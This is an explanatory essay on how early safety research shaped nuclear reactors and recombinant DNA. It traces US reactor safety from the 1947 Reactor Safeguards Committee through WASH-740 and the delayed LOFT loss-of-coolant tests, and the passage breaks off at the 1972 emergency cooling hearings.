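# Early Safety Research in Dual-Use Technologies: What It Built and How Far It Paid Off

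## What is early safety research, and how can its payoff be judged?

Early safety research studies a technology's dangers and develops the people, standards and institutions to handle them before the worst of those dangers can occur. The two best-documented cases are nuclear reactors and genetic engineering. In June 1947, before any commercial reactor existed, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), then in charge of atomic energy, set up the Reactor Safeguards Committee, an expert group on reactor hazards, according to the *ACRS History* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), today's reactor regulator. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to draw up safety rules for joining DNA from different organisms, while the hazards were still conjecture.

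Researchers who start that early have little evidence to work from, and they may spend years guarding against an accident that could never happen while missing the one that will. But if they wait until a danger is plain, factories, jobs and careers may already depend on the technology in its existing form, and changing it is slow and expensive. Lead time is the period between the start of safety work and the moment the danger becomes real. It is hard to judge whether safety work done in that time was useful, partly because its best possible result is that no harm occurs.

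### Two senses of "dual use"

Reactors and genetic engineering are both dual-use technologies, but the term has two senses. In export law, it describes things with both civil and military uses. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, a summary of European Union rules, applies it to goods, software and technology, and lists nuclear materials, facilities and equipment first among the items that need an export licence. In the life sciences, the term usually describes things that can be used to help or to harm, whoever the user is. In a 2018 letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use*, a professor of ethics at the University of Pennsylvania dated this newer sense to 2001, when researchers in Australia accidentally made a poxvirus with 100% lethality.

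The two senses don't always match in practice, since a military use can be beneficial and a harmful technology can have little military value. As the letter points out, a drug for post-traumatic stress does good in an army hospital, and a highly lethal virus makes a poor military weapon because nobody can control it after release, though that might not deter an apocalyptic cult. The broad definition covers both senses by counting a technology as dual-use if its knowledge or products serve both beneficial and harmful ends, whether civil or military. Nuclear energy met this definition from the start. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), Walker and Wellock quote the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who told a Senate committee in December 1945 that atomic power "can cure as well as kill".

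Most early safety work on both technologies dealt with accidents, not deliberate misuse. Any judgment of its payoff has to account for this, because a reactor that never leaks can still supply material for a bomb.

### Why a reactor can melt after it has stopped

A reactor makes heat by splitting heavy atoms, usually uranium. When a neutron enters a uranium nucleus and splits it, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which go on to split other nuclei in a chain reaction. The NRC's *Full-Text Glossary* defines the reaction as self-sustaining when the neutrons released in a given time at least equal those lost by escape or by absorption in material that does not split. Operators regulate the reaction with control rods, which contain a neutron absorber such as boron or hafnium. Fully inserting the rods stops the reaction almost at once.

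A reactor keeps producing heat after its control rods stop the chain reaction, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and release energy as they decay, which the rods cannot stop. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992), a chapter from a training handbook, puts this decay heat at roughly 7% of the reactor's previous power at the moment of shutdown, falling to about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. A reactor that was running at 1,000 megawatts would produce about 70 megawatts just after shutdown, enough to boil away some thirty kilograms of water every second.

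For rough sums the handbook treats the whole core as if it decayed with a single half-life, *h*:

Q = Q₀ × (1/2)^(t/h)

where Q₀ is the heat at shutdown and Q the heat after time *t*. The handbook's own percentages show how rough this is. A fall from 7% to 2% in one hour implies a half-life of about 33 minutes, while the fall from 2% to 1% over the rest of the day implies one of about 23 hours. A core holds hundreds of radioactive substances, the quick ones burn out first, and the slow ones keep it hot for weeks or months. In a large plant, as the nuclear engineer Touran (2011) notes, even 1% of full power is 30 million watts.

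A reactor needs cooling long after shutdown, and engineers worried most about an accident in which the cooling water escaped. In such a loss-of-coolant accident, the fuel can heat up until it melts and releases the radioactive fragments inside it. Designers added two main defences. An emergency core cooling system (ECCS) floods the core with water from a backup supply. If that fails, a containment building, usually made of steel-reinforced concrete, is meant to hold in what the fuel releases. Engineers call this general approach defence in depth. It uses several independent layers so that safety never depends on only one.

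### What it means to join DNA from two organisms

DNA is the long molecule that carries a cell's hereditary instructions. Recombinant DNA is made in the laboratory by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Biologists use proteins called enzymes to cut out a piece of one organism's DNA and to cut open a carrier, often a small ring of bacterial DNA called a plasmid. They use another enzyme to join the piece to the carrier, then put the carrier into a host cell, usually the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Each time the cell divides, it copies the foreign piece along with its own DNA. At one division every twenty minutes, a single bacterium becomes about a billion in ten hours. The bacteria may also make the protein that the foreign gene encodes, which is how manufacturers came to produce human insulin.

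This multiplication also worried biologists, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. If bacteria carrying, say, DNA from a tumour virus got into a laboratory worker, they might settle there, multiply and spread. Biologists could use physical containment, which keeps organisms inside the laboratory with hoods, sealed rooms and careful technique, or biological containment, which uses hosts so weakened that they should die outside the laboratory.

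The danger was more clearly established for nuclear reactors than for recombinant DNA when early safety researchers began their work. Nobody doubted that an overheated reactor core could melt or that its contents were poisonous, but engineers lacked good estimates of how often a core would melt and how much material would escape. Competent biologists disagreed about whether recombinant DNA posed any danger at all.

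### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar at the University of Aston in Britain, set out the standard version of the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is young, people can still control it but know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Once the consequences show, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

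Some of the early ignorance about a technology's effects is unavoidable, because the effects depend on what people build, how much of it they build, and how everyone else adjusts. The reasons a technology later becomes hard to change are more specific. Collingridge pointed to large units, long construction times, high capital costs and reliance on specialised infrastructure, and nuclear power was among his examples. Genus and Stirling also find two causes in his books that later writers tend to overlook. Competitors concentrate on improving the design everyone already uses, so alternatives are neglected, and the experts who know a technology best often work for the organisations with the most at stake in it.

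Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions easier to correct, rather than to improve forecasting. He wanted mistakes to come to light quickly, do little damage in the meantime and cost little to undo. He therefore preferred many small plants to a few enormous ones, even if that meant losing some economies of scale. This approach partly competes with early safety research, because money spent studying a distant accident could instead keep a second design available. But correcting mistakes as they appear works only if the first big mistake is survivable.

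A later article in the UCLA Law Review, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, accepts that the tension is real but argues that Collingridge overstated it, because knowledge and control vary separately from case to case. A new engine may emit familiar pollutants, in which case regulators know what to measure from the first day. The article treats nuclear power and early recombinant DNA research as cases where knowledge is poor but control is unusually good. Reactors are few, technically competent organisations run them, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety in principle. Biologists depend on public grants and formed a small community in which most leading figures knew one another.

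The article notes that Collingridge saw nuclear power as the strongest example of his dilemma. His reading and the article's are partly compatible, because society may find it very hard to abandon a reactor design and still manage to surround it with pumps and concrete. But if the article is right, the two best-documented cases of early safety work are also favourable ones, so a good result in them is weaker evidence for technologies with many scattered users. The article places nanotechnology and artificial intelligence in a harder group, where the technology is so loosely defined that rules can easily miss their target.

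### What early money can buy

Early investment can leave behind trained people, standards and methods, and institutions with authority. They are worth separating because they age differently.

Trained people are the most adaptable of these. Someone who has spent ten years studying how reactor fuel behaves when it overheats can work on an accident that nobody had thought of when the training began. But people also retire, change fields and go to work for the firms whose designs they used to criticise.

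Standards and methods outlast the people who wrote them, and a newcomer can apply a good one without repeating the research behind it. But a standard describes only the danger its writers had in mind, and it can be impossible to write one early in a technology's development. Walker and Wellock describe how the AEC's staff in the 1950s had to judge each reactor application separately, because several designs were competing and the technology was too new for universal rules.

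An institution has authority if it can enforce a refusal, whether through a licence, a law or a grant. Expertise alone does not confer this power. The committee that grew out of the 1947 group advised the AEC on each proposed reactor, but the AEC's commissioners made the decision. A 1954 law required those commissioners to continue the weapons programme, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock conclude that these three jobs proved incompatible within one agency. An early institution can therefore have considerable formal power but also good reasons not to use it.

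### Five tests of payoff

Five questions help to separate early work that paid off from early work that merely came early.

1. Was the danger real? A precaution against something that physics or biology rules out prevents no harm, however sensible it looked at the time. A real danger may still be a rare one, so decades without an accident do not settle the matter.
2. Was the work ready in time? An answer that arrives after the plants are running leaves their owners to refit them at great expense, or to carry on as they are.
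3. Did anyone use it? Findings can sit in a report while designers, operators or regulators do something else.
4. Would it have happened anyway? The early advocates of nuclear power understood that one bad accident could ruin the industry, so they had reasons of their own to care about safety. Early work earns credit only for the difference it made, and often that difference is a few years' head start.
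5. What did it cost? The bill includes the money, the scarce specialists who might have done something else, and any benefits that came late or never came because of the precautions.

A particular piece of safety research is unlikely to have paid off if it was badly timed, went unused, or would have happened anyway. Research on a danger that proves not to be real can still have some value. The rules written for that danger are wasted, but the people who wrote them and the body that enforces them may be in place when a real danger appears.

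A record without disasters is weak evidence that precautions worked if disasters were unlikely anyway, though pointing to that record is the most common shortcut for judging them. Suppose ten dye factories each fit a new valve to keep a storage tank from exploding, then run for twenty years without an explosion. If the chance of an explosion without the valve was 1 in 1,000 per factory-year, the factories had an 82% chance of getting through those 200 factory-years without an explosion even with no valves. If the valves cut the risk tenfold, the chance was 98%. Someone who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the valves worked should now raise that to only about 54%.

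The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed chance of an explosion without the valve. If that chance was 1 in 50, a clean record had a probability of less than 2% without valves and about 67% with them, and the same observer should be about 97% sure that the valves work. A clean record is evidence for a precaution only to the extent that accidents were likely without it. Even then, the record cannot rule out a third possibility, that the tanks could never have exploded, because twenty years without an explosion would be expected in that case too.

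Better evidence than the absence of disaster comes from experiments, from near misses in which a defence visibly worked, or from places that went without the precaution. Nuclear power has a good deal of such evidence, since many reactors have had failures that stopped short of catastrophe. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats that experience as fair support for the view that nuclear precautions work. It draws a much less certain conclusion about the early recombinant DNA experiments. Scientists assessed the risk, the research went ahead and nothing terrible followed, but it is still possible that they took a perilous step and were "simply being lucky".

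## How was reactor safety organised before commercial reactors existed?

When the Reactor Safeguards Committee began work in 1947, the AEC owned every reactor in the United States. The largest were at Hanford in Washington state, where operators had been making plutonium for bombs since 1944. Hanford's planners had relied heavily on distance from any town for safety. The committee began about three years after Hanford started operating and about ten years before the first large nuclear power station started up at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957.

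The AEC made the physicist Edward Teller chairman, a post he held for six years. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, report that friends who wanted faster progress called his group the Committee for Reactor Prevention. Teller thought engineers could not learn about reactors by trial and error, as other industries had, and would have to work through possible mistakes on paper. He reasoned that a mistake in making a car might kill up to ten people and a mistake in an aeroplane 150, but a reactor that released its radioactive contents in the wrong place could endanger a whole city.

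### The worst accident anyone could think of

The committee asked each reactor's designers to imagine the worst possible accident and to design equipment that would prevent it. Members then tried to think of something worse. If they found a plausible mishap the designers had missed, they judged the analysis inadequate. Engineers soon called the worst case used in this exercise the "maximum credible accident".

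The first engineer on the committee immediately objected to Teller that safeguards should rest on experience, and that government reactors were too new to supply any. He resigned after one meeting, citing other duties. His objection has some merit, although the only other way to get that experience was to wait for accidents. People who try to foresee accidents will miss the ones they can't imagine, and nobody could then check whether the accidents they called "credible" were likely.

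By 1951 the AEC had turned the committee's questions into a standard document, the hazards summary report. Designers had to list every feature they knew to be dangerous, give the experiments and assumptions behind their assessment, and estimate how much radioactive material a failure would release. They also had to say where spilled liquids would drain, what earthquakes of various strengths would do, and how many people and important factories lay within range.

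The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Part II*, a short history of the first civilian reactor, describes how this worked at North Carolina State College. The committee asked about runaway chain reactions, fire, sabotage, earthquakes and everyday leaks. The college chose a type of reactor whose chain reaction weakened sharply as the reactor warmed up, and surrounded it with very dense concrete. Because the college needed approval before it had a complete design, the AEC approved the reactor in two steps. The college could start building once it had dealt with the main safety issues, but the AEC withheld the fuel until the rest were settled. The reactor started up in September 1953, and a year later Congress wrote a similar procedure into law, requiring a construction permit and then an operating licence.

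In July 1953 the AEC merged Teller's group with a group that advised on reactor locations to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS). Its members were part-time consultants, and their work was growing quickly. Teller's group had met twenty times in six years, while the ACRS held seven full meetings in the year or so before April 1955. That month the AEC created its first full-time staff to evaluate reactor hazards.

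### Reactors that engineers wrecked on purpose

McCullough, Mills and Teller, in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a 1955 paper written for the ACRS, set out what the members feared. The first danger was a runaway. Most neutrons in a chain reaction appear at once, but a small fraction, under 1%, emerge up to 80 seconds later. This delay normally slows changes in power enough for the controls to keep up. If a reactor becomes so reactive that it can keep going without the late neutrons, its power multiplies by about 2.7 in each interval *T*:

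T = ℓ / k

where ℓ is the time between one generation of neutrons and the next, and *k* is the fractional excess of neutrons in each generation. For a large reactor with ℓ of a thousandth of a second and *k* of 0.01, *T* is a tenth of a second. Power then rises a thousandfold in 0.7 seconds, before an operator could do anything about it.

The second danger was decay heat. For a reactor that had run for a long time, the paper gave a better formula than a single half-life:

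P = 0.07 × P₀ × t^(−0.2)

where P₀ is the power before shutdown and *t* is the time since shutdown in seconds. Waiting ten times as long reduces the heat by only 37%. The authors suggested several kinds of standby cooling, including one driven by gravity and one with its own pipes and power supply. They also worried that hot metal might react chemically with air or water and release more energy than the runaway that had heated it.

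McCullough and his co-authors preferred reactors that would shut themselves down. In many water-cooled designs the water also slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium. If the water boils, steam pushes some of it out of the core, fewer neutrons slow down, and the chain reaction weakens. But this works only if heat gets from the fuel to the water fast enough, and engineers could not determine by calculation alone whether it would.

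In 1949 the AEC opened a remote reactor testing station in Idaho, after Teller's committee pressed for a place to make reactors fail deliberately. Engineers from Argonne National Laboratory built a small water-cooled reactor there called BORAX. In repeated tests, they shot a control rod out of its core to start a runaway reaction, and steam stopped the power surge before it did serious damage. On 22 July 1954 they made the surge violent enough to destroy the reactor. They had expected it to release about 80 million joules, but it released about 135 million and melted much of the core.

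From June 1955, other engineers continued the work with the SPERT (Special Power Excursion Reactor Test) reactors. They varied the cores and the size of the disturbance, and measured how the power surge changed. These small water reactors also limited their own surges over a wide range of conditions. In November 1962 the engineers set off a surge large enough to wreck one of them, and found that a damaging burst of pressure could follow just after the power peaked.

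These experiments are the strongest safety evidence from the period because engineers watched a defence work and then found where it failed. But the tests concerned runaway reactions in small cores that had not built up the radioactive contents of a working power reactor, so they provided little evidence about what would happen if a large reactor lost its cooling water.

### From distance to containment

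The government's early reactors had no containment buildings, so the committee relied on empty land. By 1948 it had a rule of thumb for the radius of the area from which the public should be excluded, usually cited from its report WASH-3:

R = 0.01 × √P

where *R* is in miles and *P* is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The members assumed that half of the radioactive fission products would escape in a cloud, and they allowed for weather and evacuation time. A person at the edge of the area would still receive 300 roentgens, a dose high enough to cause severe illness and some deaths. Outside it was a "hazard area" where people could live, but where the committee wanted no large towns or important industries.

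Because the radius grows with the square root of power, the excluded area grows in direct proportion to power.

| Heat output | Exclusion radius | Excluded area |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | 1 mile | 3 square miles |
| 300 megawatts | 5.5 miles | 94 square miles |
| 3,000 megawatts | 17.3 miles | 940 square miles |

A 3,000-megawatt reactor, which can supply about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, would need an empty circle of land only a little smaller than Rhode Island. But electricity companies preferred to build close to the cities they served, because long transmission lines cost money.

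In the early 1950s, General Electric's engineers enclosed a submarine test reactor at West Milton, New York, in a large steel shell. The site was 25 to 30 miles from Albany, Schenectady and Troy. Argonne soon put a gas-tight concrete building around a research reactor near Chicago, and the Shippingport reactor had containment too. McCullough and his co-authors thought a building might be enough because they expected even a destructive runaway reaction to do little mechanical damage beyond the reactor's shielding. The main task was therefore to stop radioactive gas and dust from getting out.

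After that, almost every American power reactor had a containment structure, and Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City, had two layers. Distance gives some protection whatever goes wrong inside the reactor, as long as people don't move closer, but a containment structure protects them only if it survives the accident. In 1966 reviewers realised that a melting core in a large reactor might break through it.

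The ACRS accepted the change with some discomfort. In 1958 it reviewed a reactor planned for the small town of Elk River, Minnesota. The company calculated that after a full meltdown, someone who stayed at the site boundary for eight hours could receive 4,800 rems to the thyroid from leaking iodine. That same year Clifford Beck, who led the AEC's hazards branch, said anything above 200 rems would concern him. The committee approved the site with conditions on leakage and extra land, and admitted that it had relaxed its earlier practice.

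In 1959 Beck's staff proposed a minimum exclusion distance of a quarter of a mile for reactors below 100 megawatts of heat. The old formula gave just over three miles at 100 megawatts. Industry representatives still objected, mostly because they feared that the public would remember any published number. The Atomic Energy Commission adopted a siting rule only in 1962. When it announced its guides, it said they applied mainly to reactor types with operating experience behind them, and asked for more caution with novel designs.

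### The Fermi breeder

The ACRS had already had its worst dispute with the AEC over a novel design. In January 1956, a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, later named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, on Lake Erie about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. A breeder turns ordinary uranium into plutonium while it runs, and can make at least as much fuel as it uses. This one was to be cooled by liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. It was designed to produce 100 megawatts of electricity and perhaps 300 of heat, so it would have needed about 94 square miles under the old formula. The companies had 900 acres, or 1.4 square miles, and planned a steel containment building.

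The only comparable American reactor, a very small one in Idaho, had just had an accident. On 29 November 1955, during a test that its scientists knew was risky, the fuel rods bowed as they heated, which sped up the chain reaction. An operator misunderstood an order and inserted the control rods by the slower of two methods, and part of the core melted within about two seconds.

In June 1956 the ACRS told the AEC that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure the Fermi reactor could run safely at the site. Members also doubted that the answers would arrive before the companies wanted to start the reactor. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist and one of the more optimistic members, was about 95% confident that experiments could provide the answers, and he estimated that some colleagues were only 50% confident. In a separate letter he argued for a prototype, because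 new technologies always produce surprises, often in "matters of apparently trivial detail".

The AEC kept the ACRS's letter private. On 28 June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray disclosed the letter's conclusions, reading them out to support a request for research money. The AEC then refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the letter.

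On 2 August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, with Murray against. They called the permit "conditional" because the companies still had to answer the safety questions before they could run the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance, quoted by Walker and Wellock, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied on safety, but he feared that waiting "might delay a very important program".

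The AEC had not broken any rule. The ACRS only gave advice, and Brooks himself thought the commissioners should decide how much risk to accept. But the same commissioners also had a duty to promote nuclear power. Willard Libby, another of the three who voted yes, had warned in 1955 that the new industry might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". A conditional permit also reduced the AEC's future control, because each million dollars spent on the site would make a later refusal harder. Brooks's warning about small details proved right in October 1966, when a loose piece of metal blocked the sodium flow in the Fermi reactor and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

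Congress had given the AEC responsibility for both promotion and regulation, partly because trained people were scarce and two agencies would have competed for them. After the Fermi decision, Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the joint congressional committee on atomic energy, had his staff reconsider a separate regulator, but they rejected the idea for much the same reason. Anderson chose to strengthen the ACRS instead. A 1957 law made the ACRS a statutory committee and required it to review every application for a power reactor and publish its reports. The House rejected an amendment that would have barred the AEC from licensing a reactor against the ACRS's advice. Congress separated promotion from regulation only in October 1974, in a law that Wellock and Boyle (2025) describe in *Atomic Fission* as the break-up of the AEC.

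### WASH-740 and the missing probability

Anderson also wanted to know how much harm a reactor accident could do, because Congress was considering a government insurance scheme for the industry. The AEC gave the job to Brookhaven National Laboratory, which finished its report, WASH-740, in March 1957.

Brookhaven's researchers imagined a power reactor producing 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, about 30 miles from a major city. They assumed it had run for 180 days and built up nearly its full stock of fission products. They estimated how much would escape in three accidents, where the weather would carry it, and what it would do to people and property. If the containment held, they expected no injuries. If half of the fission products escaped, they estimated zero to 3,400 deaths, zero to 43,000 injuries, and $500,000 to about $7 billion in property damage, depending mostly on the weather.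 They warned that a worse combination of conditions was possible.

The researchers were much less able to say how likely such accidents were. Reactors had not been running long enough to establish a failure rate, and nobody could reliably estimate the chance of each thing that might go wrong. The researchers therefore relied on expert opinion, and some experts refused to give a figure. Those who agreed put the chance of a major release outside containment at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per reactor per year. The report said that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact" and that probably nobody would ever know the true one.

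The researchers still used the most pessimistic of these guesses to calculate an individual's risk. With 100 reactors, a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 per reactor means one such accident every thousand years. At 3,000 deaths each, that averages three deaths a year, or a yearly risk of death of roughly 1 in 50 million for each American, against about 1 in 5,000 for car accidents. The arithmetic is correct, but the reassuring result depends entirely on the guess, and would be a hundred times too low if the guess were.

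A later attempt to replace the guess failed. In 1964 Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update, and Brookhaven's researchers found that the damage could be even worse because reactors had become larger. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the AEC then looked for a probability that would put these results in context. One contractor, working from very limited operating data, could show only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a future fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, which combined failure data with judgment, ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. The AEC's own staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the 1965 update. It did not commission a fuller attempt, WASH-1400, until the 1970s.

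The original WASH-740 had some effect on policy. It stated that no upper limit could be put on the damage, and a congressman used its figures to argue that the government might have to pay billions of dollars. Congress still passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million available from private insurers. The total was less than a tenth of the property damage in the report's worst case.

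### Foresight, experience and fear

Mazuzan and Walker regard the committee's attempt to foresee accidents as a first for any major industry. People had used steam boilers for more than a century, with many explosions, before American mechanical engineers adopted a standard design code in 1915. Reactor designers, by contrast, had containment buildings and plans for emergency cooling before any commercial plant had an accident.

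Early work on reactor safety drew on experience with boilers and with the government's own reactors. Reactor pressure vessel design borrowed heavily from the boiler code, which had been written in response to boiler explosions. The government had been running reactors since 1942 and kept encountering unexpected problems. Wellock describes the committee's alarm at signs that a runaway at Hanford could be more powerful than anyone had imagined. In 1950 its members said they would worry less if someone could show that the chance of a disaster was one in a million, but General Electric, which ran Hanford, lacked the data and computing power to do so. By 1955 McCullough and his colleagues could also cite a report on the clean-up of a damaged Canadian reactor. They wrote that it had been exceedingly lucky that no runaway had yet killed anyone.

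Fear for the industry's future was just as important. The same paper ended with a call for enough caution to prevent a catastrophe that would delay reactor development. A General Electric executive told Congress in 1957 that his company would stop work on the Dresden power station in Illinois if the insurance bill failed. Firms with that much to lose would probably have built some kind of containment without Teller's committee, especially if they wanted sites near cities. It seems less likely that they would have paid to blow up reactors in the desert or published independent experts' doubts about their own designs.

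## Did safety research keep up as reactors grew?

In 1963 the AEC was planning a test reactor in which engineers would deliberately cause a loss-of-coolant accident. That year General Electric agreed to build a complete nuclear power station at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. The station was to produce 515 megawatts of electricity, although operators had experience only with reactors of about 200 megawatts or less. General Electric expected to lose money on the contract but hoped it would attract other customers.

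Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. But the offers helped to start an ordering boom, for which Walker and Wellock give these figures:

| Year | Reactors ordered | Share of all generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4 | 17% |
| 1966 | 20 | 36% |
| 1967 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% |

The reactors also got bigger. By the time Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, 28 of them of 800 to 1,100 megawatts. Designers were extrapolating from small plants to large ones, as builders of coal-fired stations had done since the early 1950s. By the late 1960s the method was failing for coal too. One executive said his company had hoped its huge new coal units would run like the old ones, but they did not.

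Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. The average construction permit review, a process one utility executive compared to the Spanish Inquisition, lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months.

The reviewers also had harder questions to answer. The AEC informally ruled out city centres as sites but was more willing to accept suburbs, so safety depended more on the equipment inside the plant.

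### How a melted core could escape

In the early 1960s, reactor experts were confident that the containment building would hold whatever happened to the core. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) reports that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) began to doubt this in 1965. Its members worried first about the pressure vessel, the steel container, three to ten inches thick, that holds the core and its water. If the vessel broke open, it could disable the safety systems and perhaps breach the containment. The committee's chairman, W. D. Manly, told the Atomic Energy Commission that this was very improbable, but he advised that many future reactors should have some other way to hold back radioactive material if the containment failed.

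By 1966 the committee was also worried that a reactor's core could melt. The accident would start when one of the large pipes carrying water to the core broke. The water is hot and under high pressure, so much of it would turn to steam and rush out through the break. The chain reaction would stop, but decay heat would keep heating the fuel. If the emergency cooling also failed, the fuel would melt, collect at the bottom of the pressure vessel and melt through the steel. It would then fall onto the concrete floor of the containment building, and might melt through that too and sink into the ground. Engineers called this the "China syndrome" because the fuel would be moving down through the earth, as if toward China.

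The fuel could also break the containment from within. If it fell into water, it might boil the water violently enough to cause a steam explosion. Hot metal reacting with steam could release hydrogen, which might burn or explode.

These dangers grew with reactor size because decay heat is proportional to power. Just after shutdown, the core of a 200-megawatt station would still produce about 40 megawatts of heat, and the core of a 1,000-megawatt station would produce about 200. Manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in the same proportion.

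At the ACRS's urging, the AEC set up a task force in 1966 under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its members reported in October 1967 that a core was unlikely to melt and that emergency cooling designs were reliable. But they accepted that if the emergency cooling failed, the containment might fail too.

This undermined the assumption that the layers of defence were independent. If the emergency cooling failed after one pipe break in 100, and the containment failed one time in 100 for unrelated reasons, one pipe break in 10,000 would lead to a large release. But if a melted core always broke the containment, one pipe break in 100 would. The containment would then add no protection in the accident it was built for, and preventing a large release would depend entirely on the emergency cooling.

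The ACRS and the regulatory staff asked for a study of reactor designs that could survive a melted core even without emergency cooling. Milton Shaw, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor development division, ignored the requests, according to Walker. In April 1967 the ACRS also wrote to Shaw that researchers had paid too little attention to what would happen after the fuel lost its original shape. Overheated fuel rods can swell, and the committee had little information on how they would fail.

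### A test reactor ten years late

The AEC had meant to have much better evidence by then. In 1963 it began planning a reactor called LOFT, for Loss-of-Fluid Test, which would produce 50 megawatts of heat inside its own containment at the reactor testing station in Idaho. In the original plan, engineers would drain the cooling water, let the core melt and measure where the radioactive material went. The AEC hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965.

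LOFT was important because the other experiments were so small. Researchers at two national laboratories were melting fuel samples of no more than thirty grams to see what escaped. Theos Thompson, an ACRS member from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the whole safety research programme was about ten years behind the times. The expected date of LOFT's main test kept moving back:

| Date of forecast | When nuclear loss-of-coolant tests were expected |
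|---|---|
| January 1964 | By winter 1968 |
| July 1965 | April 1969 |
| 1967 | May 1971 to September 1972 |
| Early 1970 | Late 1974 |
| What happened | First test in December 1978 |

At first, nobody in charge treated safety research as urgent. In 1965 the AEC's commissioners set up a committee to decide which safety experiments should come first. It met fourteen times in about four months without setting any priorities. The boom in reactor orders had not yet begun, and the commissioners saw the research mainly as a way to get reactors approved for cities.

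After Ergen's task force began its work, the AEC changed LOFT's purpose from watching a core melt to testing whether emergency cooling could save it. This was a more useful experiment, but it required a new design that almost stopped construction for two years. Shaw also complained that the contractor, Phillips Petroleum, was managing the project badly. Phillips objected to Shaw's demand that LOFT meet the quality standards of a commercial plant, since engineers were going to put it through an accident anyway, but Shaw feared that a faulty part would spoil the results.

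Money was also short. The AEC's spending on safety research had risen from about $24 million in fiscal 1963 to an estimated $35.4 million in fiscal 1966, of which LOFT was to get $5.2 million. Then the cost of the Vietnam War and new social programmes led the government's budget office to look for savings elsewhere. Its officials asked why safety research should cost more each year when the AEC was licensing reactors it had judged safe. The AEC replied that it had issued many construction permits but still had safety questions to settle before those plants could run.

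The budget office allowed funding to grow much less than the AEC wanted, and an increasing share of it went to breeder reactors. The AEC and its congressional committee expected breeders to provide almost unlimited fuel. Breeders had their own safety problems to study, but they were a future technology, while electricity companies were ordering dozens of water-cooled reactors. The AEC moved money from LOFT and other water-reactor research to breeders over the objections of the ACRS and the regulatory staff.

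Reactor manufacturers thought much of the water-reactor research was unnecessary. In 1967 Theodore Rockwell, who chaired an industry task force, complained that the AEC was spending too much on research into very unlikely accidents. He did not believe that large pipes would snap cleanly in two, as the experiments assumed they would. The following year manufacturers told the AEC that their designs were safe enough without major new research. But Raymond Fraley, the ACRS's executive secretary, had written in March 1967 that it was hard to say "just how much margin, if any, exists". Rockwell had a reasonable point about which accidents to study first, though the manufacturers had no test of a complete emergency cooling system to support their confidence.

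### Nine inches of core

While LOFT was under construction, engineers in Idaho ran preliminary experiments on a much smaller apparatus called Semiscale. Its electrically heated imitation core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. In late 1970 and early 1971, the engineers let the hot water escape through a simulated pipe break and then injected emergency cooling water. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

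In a pressurised-water reactor, emergency water has to flow down a gap between the core and the vessel wall before it can rise through the fuel. In the experiments, high-pressure steam blocked this flow and swept the water out through the broken pipe. The investigators had not predicted this, so the result cast doubt on their calculations as well as on the equipment.

There were good reasons not to apply the 90% figure to real reactors. The apparatus differed from a power reactor in size, design and how its channels guided the water. A small vessel also has more hot wall per litre of water than a large one. The AEC's regulatory staff took the result seriously but did not think it proved that existing designs were fundamentally flawed. Their position was defensible, but they could not confirm it with a larger test because LOFT was not ready.

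The AEC tried to settle the matter quietly. It withheld the results even from its congressional oversight committee. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, telephoned the White House budget office to ask for more money for water-reactor safety, the first time he had made such a request by phone. In June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem, the AEC published interim criteria for emergency cooling. The criteria in effect limited how much heat a reactor could produce, so some plants would have to run at lower power.

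News of the experiments came out anyway. Critics called for a halt to licensing and the closure of the 11 plants they counted as operating. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology, called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless". Some scientists at the AEC's laboratories shared part of this concern. According to *Seventies*, an online history of reactor safety, a licensing board then announced that it did not know enough about emergency cooling to approve new applications.

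### The cooling hearings

The AEC opened a single public hearing in January 1972 to avoid arguing the same question over every plant. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a group of eighteen electricity companies and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. AEC employees sat as the hearing board. The hearing took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages.

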